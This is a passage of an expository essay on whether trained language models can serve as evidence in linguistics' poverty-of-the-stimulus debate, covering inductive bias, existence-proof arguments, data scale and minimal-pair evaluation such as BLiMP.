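# Trained neural networks as scientific evidence: the test case of linguistics

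## The dispute over innate grammar and the case for consulting networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Training, an automatic process of trial and correction, sets these values. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from their context. After training on enough text, it handles grammar well. It makes verbs agree with subjects several words back and puts the words of a question in the right order. No programmer gave it a rule for either, and nobody has a written record of what it learned instead.

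Scientists in many fields face the question of whether they can treat a trained neural network as evidence about the domain it learned from. Linguistics is a good test case because linguists have argued since the 1960s over whether a child could acquire the grammar of a language without being born with some knowledge of grammar, and a learning machine might help to answer that question.

Nativists hold that learning a grammar requires innate constraints specific to language, and empiricists deny this. The labels are slightly misleading, since hardly anyone in the dispute believes in a blank slate. Pearl's *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* repeats the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that even a behaviorist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". The two camps disagree about whether any of the child's innate equipment serves language alone. Nativists believe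 that some of it does, and they call that part universal grammar. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) points out that, in the tradition founded by the linguist Noam Chomsky, universal grammar has had to explain both how children learn so much from limited input and why human languages are the way they are. If children can consider only certain grammars, only languages with those grammars will last.

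### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

The best-known case for universal grammar starts from what children hear. Poverty of the stimulus is the claim that a child's input is too sparse to single out the grammar the child ends up with, so that innate constraints must make up the difference. Chomsky named the argument in 1980, and within twenty years it had spread to reference books and to the journal *Science*. Yet hardly anyone had stated it, according to Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*. They found writers mixing and matching from thirteen separate claims, about how fast children learn, how many slips of the tongue they hear, how little they hear about what is ungrammatical, and so on. The argument they thought strongest was none of the thirteen. They took it from the linguists Norbert Hornstein and David Lightfoot, who had written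 in 1981 that people come to know things about their language for which the speech they heard as children held no evidence. Pullum and Scholz wrote this argument out as a deduction, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Children learn their first language either from experience alone, by the methods they use for learning other things, or with the help of innate information about language.
2. A child who learns from experience alone cannot learn anything for which she lacks crucial evidence.
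3. Children do learn things about their language for which they lack crucial evidence.
4. So children do not learn their first language from experience alone.
5. So they learn it with the help of innate information about language.

Steps 4 and 5 follow from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Pullum and Scholz accept premise 1 for the sake of argument and treat premise 2 as true by definition. That leaves premise 3 open to dispute, which is a factual claim about particular pieces of grammar and what children have heard.

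Pearl's version reaches a more modest conclusion. The data from which a child could learn some piece of grammar fit more than one hypothesis, but children still arrive at the right one, so they bring some prior knowledge or ability to the task. That knowledge or ability may not be innate, because a three-year-old may be relying on something she worked out at two. Even if it is innate, it may not be specific to language. An inborn preference for compact descriptions, for example, could help with grammar but would also help with much else. Nativists need only one piece of innate linguistic knowledge to be right, as Pearl observes, whereas their opponents have to show for every proposed piece that children can do without it. No single experiment, on a child or a machine, could therefore establish empiricism.

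### Two rules that agree on simple questions

The most famous example concerns yes/no questions. English forms them by moving an auxiliary verb (a helper such as "is", "can" or "has") to the front, so "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" A child who hears only short questions could settle on either of two rules: move the main auxiliary (the one in the main clause), or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules give the same result when a sentence has only one auxiliary.

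The two rules produce different questions from "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" Moving the first one gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no speaker of English accepts. The main-auxiliary rule depends on phrase structure, since finding the right verb requires knowing that "the man who is tall" is a single phrase. Linguists call a learner who follows such a rule a hierarchical generalizer. The first-auxiliary rule depends only on word order, and a learner who follows it generalizes linearly.

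Chomsky claimed that a person might go through "much or all of his life" without meeting a question that distinguishes the two rules. Yet in an experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children as young as three avoided the mistake. If both statements are true, premise 3 seems true as well.

A good deal depends on what counts as evidence. Linguists distinguish positive evidence, about what belongs to the language, from negative evidence, about what does not. They also distinguish direct evidence, which contains the construction in question, from indirect evidence, which usually comes from related constructions and always calls for an inference. For the question rule, the four combinations look like this:

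| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An adult asks, "Is the man who is tall happy?" | An adult objects, "You can't say 'Is the man who tall is happy?'" |
| Indirect | Other sentences show that "the man who is tall" behaves as a unit | The wrong form never turns up where the child would expect it |

Adults rarely correct children's grammar outright, and children seem to ignore them when they do, so the older literature mostly made the strong assumption that children learn from direct positive evidence. Pearl reviews work by Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin in which learners can cope with noisy input in a reasonable time if they treat sufficiently improbable sentences as ungrammatical, which is a use of indirect negative evidence. She also describes a statistical learner, built by Amy Perfors and colleagues, that chose among types of grammar for the language as a whole. It drew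 on all kinds of utterances that children hear, whereas earlier work had considered only questions. With a built-in preference for simplicity, it chose a hierarchical grammar. However, the researchers had included that grammar among the learner's options, and it is still open whether a child needs innate linguistic knowledge to come up with such options.

Direct positive evidence does not show a child which sentences are ungrammatical. A child who hears "Is the man who is tall happy?" learns that the main auxiliary may move, but the question also fits the rule "move any auxiliary you like". Pullum and Scholz credit this point to the linguist Robert Freidin but set it aside to study a simpler matter, how often children hear the crucial questions.

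### How many crucial questions is enough

They searched the *Wall Street Journal* and found a crucial question at the fifteenth question mark. Counting both yes/no questions and those with words such as "how" and "where", they estimated that at least 1 percent of all questions were crucial. By their estimate, a three-year-old who had heard ten million words, their figure for a child in a family on welfare, would have heard 750,000 questions, 7,500 of them crucial.

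The *Wall Street Journal* is not representative of what toddlers hear, so Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied with transcripts of adults talking to two children, Nina and Adam. In 66,871 adult sentences, they found no yes/no questions of the crucial kind, but they found eighteen relevant questions of other types, such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" Fourteen of the eighteen were in the speech to Nina.

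Legate and Yang conceded that no one could say how many examples a child needs, so they looked for another part of grammar to use as a comparison. English-speaking children stop dropping the subjects of their sentences at about three, close to the age of the youngest children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment. They are supposed to learn this from sentences with "there" as a dummy subject, which make up about 1.2 percent of what adults say. The crucial questions make up 0.03 percent of the sentences in Nina's transcripts, one-fortieth of that share. The comparison assumes that the two lessons are equally hard and that children learn each one only from direct evidence. Pearl notes how heavily reasoning of this kind depends on the phrase "all else being equal."

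The two counts are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. If crucial questions are as common among questions generally as they were in the speech to Nina and Adam, a child who has heard 750,000 questions has heard about 340 to 510 crucial ones. Pullum and Scholz had already allowed that their estimate might be ten times too high, and asked whether 750 would not be enough. Neither side could say, because how many examples are enough depends on the learner as much as on the corpus.

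Both sides also assumed that a learner without innate help would need crucial questions. Pullum and Scholz list this "indispensability" among five things that a defender of the argument must establish. They treat it as a matter for the mathematics of learning and do not challenge it for yes/no questions.

### Inductive bias

The conclusions a learner draws from data depend on the assumptions it starts with. Legate and Yang list some of the other rules that fit simple questions: move the last auxiliary, move the auxiliary that most closely follows a noun, or move the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. Simple questions alone give a learner no reason to reject even the absurd prime-number rule.

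Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data equally well. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate it with points on a graph. A straight line and a wildly bending curve may both pass through every point, so the preference for the line cannot come from the points. More points would rule out that curve but leave countless others. Similarly, however many sentences a child has heard, there are rules that fit all of them but make different predictions about the next one. Futrell and Mahowald therefore think it makes no sense to ask what a learner can get "from the data alone". They compare it to asking how close a runner can get to the finish line without saying where the race began.

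Universal grammar is a proposal about children's inductive bias, usually a hard bias that excludes linear rules, so that no amount of input could lead a child to them. A soft bias would leave such rules available but make them less attractive. Statisticians long believed that good learners needed hard limits, because a very flexible learner would memorize its examples and generalize badly. Large neural networks cast doubt on that belief in the late 2010s. They are large enough to memorize all their training data, yet they still generalize, often better than more restricted networks, apparently because something in the training steers them towards simple solutions. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that innate hard limits no longer seem logically necessary, although children may still have them.

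### How a language model gives a sentence a probability

In 1957, long before such networks existed, Chomsky argued that statistics could not capture grammar. He compared two sentences, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but speakers can tell that only the first is grammatical. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English. He reasoned that any statistical model would therefore rule out both as equally "remote" from English, and so being grammatical cannot be the same as being statistically likely.

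The reasoning works against a model that only counts. Early statistical models estimated the likelihood of a sequence from how often its parts occurred in a corpus, and the simplest ones gave zero probability to any combination that never occurred there. Current language models work differently, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains for newcomers. A program first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics"). The network starts with random numbers, so its first predictions are no better than chance. Given a stretch of text such as "The cat is on the", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error.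 Over billions of training steps, the predictions become very good.

Forecasts for single tokens yield a probability for a whole sentence by multiplication. For a sentence made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ,

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given". "The cat sleeps" thus gets the probability of "The" at the start, times that of "cat" after "The", times that of "sleeps" after "The cat". No factor is ever exactly zero, even for words that have never stood side by side. And because the network comes to represent words with similar surroundings in similar ways, what it has absorbed about other adjectives and nouns carries over to "green ideas". A model of this kind can give Chomsky's two strings very different probabilities without having met either.

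Half of his point still holds, because a sentence's probability is different from its grammaticality. Futrell and Mahowald cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired". The grammatical sentence is about 64 times less probable only because its words are rarer. To learn about grammar from such probabilities, researchers have to compare sentences that are alike in other respects.

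### Why linguists turned to networks

For a long time, few networks handled grammar well enough to be worth consulting. In 2011, one of the best available produced phrases like "consistent street forests", and its makers thought it surprisingly good. By 2016, networks had begun to get subject-verb agreement right, and today's leading models pass the standard tests of English grammar.

Networks attracted attention because each older method of finding out what can be learned from an input had left something out. Counting crucial sentences leaves out the learner, and mathematical theorems about learning tend to leave out the real input. Many took a result that E. Mark Gold published in 1967 as proof that the stimulus is poor, but it required the learner to succeed on every possible presentation of a language, including those contrived to mislead, a requirement no child faces. A third approach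 calculates how much realistic input an ideal learner would need, but the result depends on how the researcher chooses to write down the competing grammars. English speakers can shorten "want to" in "Who do you wanna rescue?" but not in "Who do you wanna do the rescuing?", and Pearl reports that Anne Hsu and Nick Chater calculated that learning this would take thousands of years.

A researcher can train a network on text she chooses and see which questions it prefers, without listing the candidate rules beforehand. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, call such models a computational test of the poverty-of-the-stimulus claim because their design includes no constraints specific to language. They can be used to test the assumption that neither side questioned in 2002. If a network trained without any crucial questions still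 prefers "Is the man who is tall happy?", then at least one learner without innate grammar does not need them, and premise 3 loses its support for this rule.

The measurement is indirect because a network also has an inductive bias, which comes from its architecture and training procedure and which nobody has fully described. A network's success therefore shows what that network can learn from the input, and its failure may be due to the input or to the network. The most capable networks have also been trained on far more words than any child hears, so the open questions are how little input suffices and what the results imply about people. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi claims that language models refute Chomsky's approach. At the other extreme is the view that they are about as relevant to linguistics as submarines are to the study of fish.

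### Predictor, adviser, object of study

Some of this disagreement arises because a science can use networks for quite different purposes, one of which is prediction. Neuroscientists use the internal states of language models to predict activity in the language areas of the brain, and for that purpose accuracy is enough. Futrell and Mahowald report that critics liken neural networks to the epicycles of Ptolemaic astronomy. Enough epicycles can approximate any path through the sky, so their success in tracking the planets revealed nothing about why planets move as they do. This seems right as an objection to inferring explanations from accurate predictions.

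Linguists can also ask a chatbot for advice, such as an analysis of a construction or a hypothesis to test. Millière and Buckner include research among the uses that people have proposed for language models. The evidence for a suggestion then comes from the checks it passes afterwards. If a proposed rule fits the sentences of the language, it does not matter whether it came from a machine or a colleague, or how either of them arrived at it.

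Most of what follows concerns networks as objects of study, much like a biologist's laboratory animals. Researchers ask what a network learned, from which input, and by what internal means. They can choose every sentence it is trained on, retrain it with one construction missing, or alter its internal state, none of which they could do to a child. Futrell and Mahowald recount a precedent from vision science. Engineers had designed a network to classify images, without trying to model the brain. When neuroscientists examined a network of that design, they found that its early layers detected edges, as cells in the visual cortex do, and that its later layers corresponded to later stages of visual processing in primates. The correspondence is less clear so far for language, partly because no animal can stand in for a human speaker in the laboratory.

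## What a network that learns grammar proves

The simplest way to bring a trained network into the dispute over innate grammar is to offer it as an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because someone has found or built one case of it. The argument runs:

1. The network started without any constraints specific to language.
2. It acquired grammar from text.
3. So a learner does not need constraints specific to language in order to acquire grammar.

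A single network that learned grammar without a built-in universal grammar would be enough to show that learning grammar does not require one, just as a single airplane was enough to show that flight does not require feathers. Children could still have a universal grammar, but the network would remove a main reason for believing that they do, which is that they could not learn a language otherwise.

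In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Piantadosi makes a bold version of the argument. He writes that language models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" from Chomsky's school. He is impressed that they get so far by predicting text, without being told what a noun is or where a phrase ends. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT for a short story explaining how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier. The story was coherent and grammatical, and beyond the first sentence he could find no matching text online.

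Ben Ambridge, who studies how children acquire language, is a less likely defender of language models as evidence, since he writes in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald that he would uninvent them if he could. He uses them to challenge a view more widely held than universal grammar. Most researchers in his field, including many who reject Chomsky's views, think children acquire abstract categories such as noun and verb, with rules for combining them. In 1979 the psychologist Steven Pinker ridiculed the idea that a learner could manage by noting which words appear in the same places. Having heard "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits", such a learner would conclude that "rabbits" can go wherever "fish" can, and would say "must rabbits". Ambridge answers that language models start with no categories and still acquire grammar. He admits that they need implausible amounts of text and have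 no contact with the world the text describes, but thinks this does not matter for an existence proof.

Ambridge also doubts that networks end up with categories in any ordinary sense. The existence proof does not depend on whether they do, since it concerns only what networks start with. Piantadosi believes that networks develop representations of phrase structure during training.

### Networks have biases of their own

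Piantadosi describes the design of language models as "relatively unconstrained". In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) ask why engineers would then spend so much effort adjusting it. They quote the computational linguist Marco Baroni's view that networks are "linguistic theories, not blank slates", and cite Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz's point that not knowing a network's biases does not mean it has none.

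Their best evidence is an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained networks of several designs on a small set of examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, apparently learned the hierarchical rule. An older design, the LSTM, also did so when it had attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on any earlier part of its input, but it learned the linear rule without it. The examples were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the design, although none of the designs had anything built in specifically for grammar.

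This rules out a blank slate. The existence proof requires only that none of the network's biases be specific to language, and attention does not look specific to language, since networks that use it also process images. In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Heinz and Rawski argue that every supposedly general bias is specific in another way, because it depends on a particular design and suits particular tasks. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every possible learner would then count as domain-specific, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. In cognitive science, a learner is domain-general if its biases do not limit it to learning language.

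Futrell and Mahowald seem right about the term, but how networks got their biases remains in doubt. Engineers first built the transformer for machine translation, and they have kept the designs that did well on text. This selection could favor biases that suit language even if no one wrote in a rule of grammar. Futrell and Mahowald themselves think the biases of current networks partly match the structure of human languages. So the existence proof shows at most that a learner with suitable general biases can acquire grammar, not how unusual such learners are.

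### The comparison with epicycles

Other critics object that networks have too little bias to be informative, and compare them to Ptolemy's epicycles. Elliot Murphy and colleagues defend this comparison in their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. They argue that networks can mimic many features of language because they are universal function approximators, meaning that a network with enough units can approximate practically any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes.

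This comparison is a weak objection to the existence proof. The proof calls for a learner with no special aptitude for language, and a device that could have learned anything equally well would be an ideal example. The comparison is a stronger objection to the claim that the network acquired grammar, because the network may only have fitted its training text and learned nothing that extends to new sentences.

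Piantadosi has an illustration that helps here, though he uses it to argue that a trained network amounts to a theory. A physicist does not know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to the square of distance. She writes an equation that covers both possibilities,

F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²),

where F is the force and r the distance, and looks for the value of α that best fits her measurements. A value near 1 favors simple distance and a value near 0 favors the square. The equation could have fitted either law, yet the value of α tells her something, because the measurements determined it. In a network, billions of adjustable numbers take the place of α.

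In the illustration, a few good measurements are enough to determine α. But a network large enough to memorize its training text has countless parameter settings that fit the text equally well, and many of them would do badly on new text.

Statisticians check for this with held-out data, examples they keep back from training. As they make a model more flexible, its error on held-out data first falls, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to memorize accidents of the training examples. The standard advice was to stop at the bottom of this U-shaped curve. In the late 2010s, researchers found that if they kept making models more flexible, past the point where a model could memorize every training example, the error fell a second time, a pattern they call double descent. Futrell and Mahowald attribute it to a soft bias towards simple solutions,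 which grows stronger as models become more flexible.

One of their examples shows how a network can represent a rule and still be unlikely to learn it. The rule is that a string of 0s and 1s is acceptable if it contains an odd number of 1s, so changing any single digit reverses the answer. A transformer can represent this rule, but only with finely balanced settings, and changing them slightly produces a different rule that depends less on single digits. Training adjusts the settings in small steps, so it is unlikely to reach the ones this rule needs. Human languages also seem to avoid rules of this sort. No language we know of requires a word to contain an odd number of some sound. People can work out whether someone who is "not not not not wearing a tie" is wearing one, but they find it hard, so the avoidance looks more like a soft bias than a hard limit.

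The epicycle comparison therefore rests on a confusion between what a network can represent and what it tends to learn. (Whether networks also learn thoroughly unnatural languages easily is a disputed experimental question.) Heinz and Rawski object that soft biases depend on hidden hard ones, such as a fixed set of hypotheses and assumptions about how the data are sampled, and that a preference for simplicity helps only where it matches the problem. Futrell and Mahowald essentially agree that the preference must match the problem. They reply that every learner has limits on what it can learn, and that the surprise was how little those limits explain. Double descent shows that very flexible learners can generalize well, but it does not show that any network has generalized correctly about a particular rule of English.

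### Whether what the network acquired is grammar

Katzir (2023), in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, describes a rule that networks had failed to learn. The linguist John Ross noticed in 1967 that when "and" joins two clauses and one of them contains a gap, the other must contain a gap too. English speakers accept "the book that Mary wrote and John reviewed", where both verbs lack an object, but reject "the book that Mary wrote and John reviewed the film", where only "wrote" lacks one. In April 2023 Katzir gave GPT-4 a similar pair of sentences, and it preferred the wrong one. He and two colleagues had already tested four other language models on the rule, and all four failed.

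Results like these go out of date quickly. Murphy and colleagues had also criticized models for how they handled sentences built from invented words, such as "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts". Futrell and Mahowald were not sure how they would respond to this example themselves, but they gave it to the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude and found the answers excellent.

But most such successes are in English. In another of the commentaries, Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues report how leading models of 2024 handled a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99 percent of the grammatical sentences and 0.3 percent of the ungrammatical ones. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. The researchers estimate that children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most twenty million words, while the largest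 Icelandic corpus online contains about 2.6 billion.

An existence proof needs only one success, so failures elsewhere limit what it proves but do not refute it. A network that has mastered English agreement shows that English agreement can be learned without innate grammar, but it doesn't show whether Ross's rule can be. Empiricists therefore have to repeat the argument for each piece of grammar.

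Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, would not accept any number of successes as evidence about human language. In their view, human language is a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, which a person may or may not put into words. Language models analyze "externalized" strings, the flat sequences of words that people speak or write, and calculate probabilities over them. Bolhuis and colleagues see nothing new in this, since the mathematician Andrei Markov was already counting how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913.

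Futrell and Mahowald call this line of thought the String Statistics Strawman. They argue that training a model on strings does not limit it to representing strings. Children also learn from sound in which nobody has marked the phrases, and no one concludes that they can represent only sound. A probabilistic model can also represent hierarchy. For example, a probabilistic context-free grammar consists of rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", each with a probability, so it assigns a sentence both a phrase structure and a probability.

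*One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) describes a learner with general-purpose constraints that received only strings of letters. Its hypotheses were small computer programs, and it often needed only five to ten strings to find the right kind of program. In one case, the strings were sequences such as "ab" and "aabb", in which some number of a's comes before the same number of b's. The program it found for this pattern calls itself to place one "ab" inside another. A learner can therefore get from flat strings to a recursive rule, although this one was not a neural network. Futrell and Mahowald say that whether a particular network has done the same is a question for experiments, including ones that look inside it.

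### Learnable in principle, and learnable by a child

Even if a network started without language-specific constraints and acquired some piece of grammar, it may have needed far more text than a child ever hears. Kodner and colleagues estimate that a child hears at most ten million words a year. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, trained on 300 billion words and pieces of words, about ten thousand times what a three-year-old has heard even at that rate. The text also differs in kind from what a child hears. Mark Dingemanse and Christine Cuskley, in their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, mention court evidence that Meta trained its Llama models on a library of pirated books that included thousands of works on linguistics. They remark that a child's command of Russian cases would amaze us less if she had read virtually every description of them.

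Because of this difference in input, it is important to separate two claims that nativists have made about a given piece of grammar:

- **Unlearnable in principle:** without innate constraints specific to language, no amount of text would be enough to learn it.
- **Unlearnable from a child's input:** without such constraints, what a child has heard by the age at which she knows it would not be enough.

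A large language model that learns a piece of grammar refutes the claim that this piece is unlearnable in principle. The result matters because serious researchers made such claims. As late as 2015, Martin Everaert, Chomsky and others maintained that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right formal structures.

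Mathematicians had challenged the same claim before large models existed. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) presents a proof that, under fairly general conditions, a learner can identify exactly the process that generates a language's sentences from positive examples alone, provided the sample is typical and long enough. The proof assumes that the input is a fair sample of what speakers say, so the learner can also learn from what never appears. Katzir, a critic of the existence proof, grants that a learner with suitable biases could in principle learn grammar. But theorems of this kind can rely on learners that nobody could build. Kodner and colleagues point out that in a related proof, by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, the ideal learner performs calculations that no computer could carry out. Language models avoid this objection because they are real machines that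 have already learned from text.

None of this bears on the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which claims that grammar cannot be learned from a child's input alone. A model trained on much of the internet has had a great many questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?" in its training data, so its success cannot show whether a learner could learn grammar without them. Katzir adds that it would make no difference if the next GPT mastered Ross's rule, because he is concerned with whether models and people learn the same things from similar amounts of language.

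Piantadosi expected methods for training on small amounts of text to improve. Kodner and colleagues doubted that the industry would put much effort into this and argued that success would not help his case. They explained that, according to learning theory, there is a trade-off between the range of things a learner can learn, the kinds of data it can learn them from, and the time and computing power it needs. A model that learns grammar from little data must therefore have helpful constraints built in, and they asked what those would be if not some form of universal grammar.

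The biases that help a network learn language could be general ones, such as a preference for compact descriptions. If every such bias counted as universal grammar, nativism would be true by definition. Futrell and Mahowald add that researchers have tried building phrase structure into networks. Those networks learned from somewhat less text but still needed far more than children do. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that there is no evidence that linguistic structure is the main thing the networks lack. Built-in structure could still matter, since the researchers may have chosen the wrong structure or built it in badly.

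### Why success tells more than failure

To test whether grammar can be learned from a child's input, researchers need a network trained on no more input than a child gets. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in 2022 that success in such a test is more informative than failure. If a network with no advantage over a child acquires a grammatical rule, then a child's input is enough to learn that rule without innate grammar. If the network fails, the input may be too poor, or the network may be a poor learner.

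Katzir describes a case in which the learner was clearly at fault, because the patterns it failed on were learnable. He and his colleagues found that several kinds of neural network did badly on letter patterns in which, for example, the a's must match the c's in number and the b's must match the d's. They then trained networks by a different criterion, minimum description length, which minimizes the combined length of the network's own description and the data as encoded with its help. These networks found perfect solutions to patterns that the conventionally trained ones had failed to learn.

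The same caution applies to Ross's rule. Katzir reasonably infers from the failure of language models that children must have a suitable bias. But that bias need not be specific to language. Minimum description length, for example, worked very well on his letter patterns and isn't specific to language.

It is also hard to say when a network has no advantage over a child. Warstadt and Bowman accept training on 100 million words, roughly what a ten-year-old has heard. Kodner and colleagues object that English-speaking children already use agreement, word endings and many of the main sentence patterns by age three or four, after hearing a third as much. The network also has disadvantages, because a child can see what people are talking about and can reply. These disadvantages make a network's success more impressive and its failure harder to interpret, but how much they matter depends on the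 rule being learned. Katzir knows of no reason to think that information from outside language would help anyone learn where the gaps go in clauses joined by "and".

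## Measuring grammatical knowledge from a network's probabilities

A language model assigns each sentence a probability rather than classifying it as acceptable or unacceptable. After training a network on a child's input, an experimenter therefore has to infer from these probabilities whether the network has learned a given rule.

Researchers usually take the logarithm of a sentence's probability, which turns a product of many small numbers into a sum:

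log P(w₁, …, wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

They call the negative of this number surprisal, so improbable sentences have high surprisal. In base 2, GPT-2's figures for "Snails died the old" and "The ancient crustaceans expired" become surprisals of 49 and 55, so the ungrammatical sentence is still the more probable one. Futrell and Mahowald point out that ranking sentences this way would fail even for an ideal statistical model, because a sentence's probability depends on its length, its plausibility and how common its words are.

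Evelina Leivada and colleagues think this undermines the whole approach. People can judge a sentence on its own, so if probability revealed grammaticality, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why no such cut-off can exist. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so only finitely many strings can be more probable than the ungrammatical "Snails died the old", and infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable.

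Correcting a sentence's probability for length and word frequency helps only a little. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from five English test sets and scored them in five ways, using GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. Even with the best score, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

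### Minimal pairs

Researchers get around the problem by comparing sentences that are alike in other respects. In 2016, Tal Linzen and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, changed the verb from singular to plural or the reverse, and checked which version received the higher probability. The original and the altered sentence form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and one not. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Everything before the verb is the same, so the experimenter only needs to check whether

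P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

If so, researchers say that the network prefers the correct form. They mean only that it assigns that form a higher probability.

Hu and colleagues give a formal reason why this should work. Suppose that a writer first settles on a message m and then puts it into words. Each message has one grammatical wording, s, and with some small probability ε the writer makes a mistake. Let s′ be an ungrammatical string one mistake away from s. Then, approximately,

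P(s) = (1 − ε) × P(m) and P(s′) = ε × A × P(m),

where A is a constant that allows for the number of different mistakes the writer could have made and for other messages that could have led to s′. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(m). What remains depends on the mistake and no longer on how likely anyone was to express that message.

The cancellation fails when the two strings suggest different messages. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. A reader would take "The moon emerge" as a mistaken attempt at "The moon emerges", which is a much more likely message.

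Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Within pairs, the probabilities of the good and the bad sentence rose and fell together, as the equations predict. Larger differences in log probability also went with larger differences in people's ratings. In English this relationship weakened as the pairs became less alike in meaning, but in Chinese it showed no clear trend. The English models chose correctly in about 80 percent of standard minimal pairs, not far above the 75 percent for unmatched sentences, so the case for pairing depends more on the reasoning than on the gain in accuracy.

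A single pair still leaves one thing uncontrolled, which is that "is" may simply be a commoner word than "are". Psycholinguists deal with this by crossing two factors, here the number of the subject and the number of the verb. The following probabilities are invented to show how the design works:

| Beginning of the sentence | "are" comes next | "is" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 3% | 4% |
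| The key to the cabinet | 0.5% | 8% |

This imaginary network fails the simple test on the first row, because it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after a plural subject. But changing "key" to "keys" raises the ratio of "are" to "is" twelvefold, from 1/16 to 3/4. The network is therefore sensitive to the subject's number, but fails the test because of a general bias towards "is".

Real results for GPT-2, which Futrell and Mahowald reproduce, show a milder version of this. After plural subjects, GPT-2 always preferred the plural verb. After singular subjects, it preferred the singular verb in 79 percent of cases. When the verb stayed the same and the subject changed, "is" was always more probable after the singular subject, and "are" was more probable after the plural subject 95 percent of the time. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85 percent of the time.

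The best-known collection of minimal pairs is BLiMP (Warstadt and colleagues, 2020). It has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, generated from templates and covering 12 grammatical phenomena. For comparison, 20 paid volunteers each judged 335 pairs. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) treat a score near 90 percent as roughly the level of an individual person, and report that the volunteers' combined answers were right 96 percent of the time. BLiMP mostly covers core grammar that any large text would illustrate. The rarer constructions in arguments about the poverty of the stimulus need separate tests, such as PoSH-Bench by Yang and colleagues. A network trained on ten million words scores about 65 percent on PoSH-Bench.

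Building such tests for other languages takes care. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages, made by altering a verb's agreement. This method would produce faulty pairs in Turkish, where speakers may leave the plural off a verb with a plural subject. In the Turkish sentences that Jumelet and colleagues counted, writers left it off 84 percent of the time when the subject came first, so a network that preferred the "wrong" verb there would be following Turkish usage. They therefore used annotated texts to check that each kind of agreement was compulsory before building pairs from it. Across 42 models, accuracy depended strongly on the model's size and on how common the language was in its training text.

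### Passing the test without the rule

A network can choose the right member of a minimal pair for reasons unrelated to the rule. The simplest language models, n-gram models, predict each word from only the n − 1 words before it. A two-word model compares only "cabinet are" with "cabinet is", so it can't use "keys". An n-gram model needs n to be at least five to use "keys" in this example, and adding words between the subject and the verb raises that minimum. In many other pairs, however, a model could choose correctly from nearby words alone.

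In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen trained a two-word model, which predicts each word from the one before it, on speech to young children. They then compared the probabilities it gave to pairs of questions such as "Is the man who is tall happy?" and "Is the man who tall is happy?" The model usually gave the correct question the higher probability, although it could not represent phrases. This looked like evidence that the speech children hear helps them learn grammar more than nativists had supposed.

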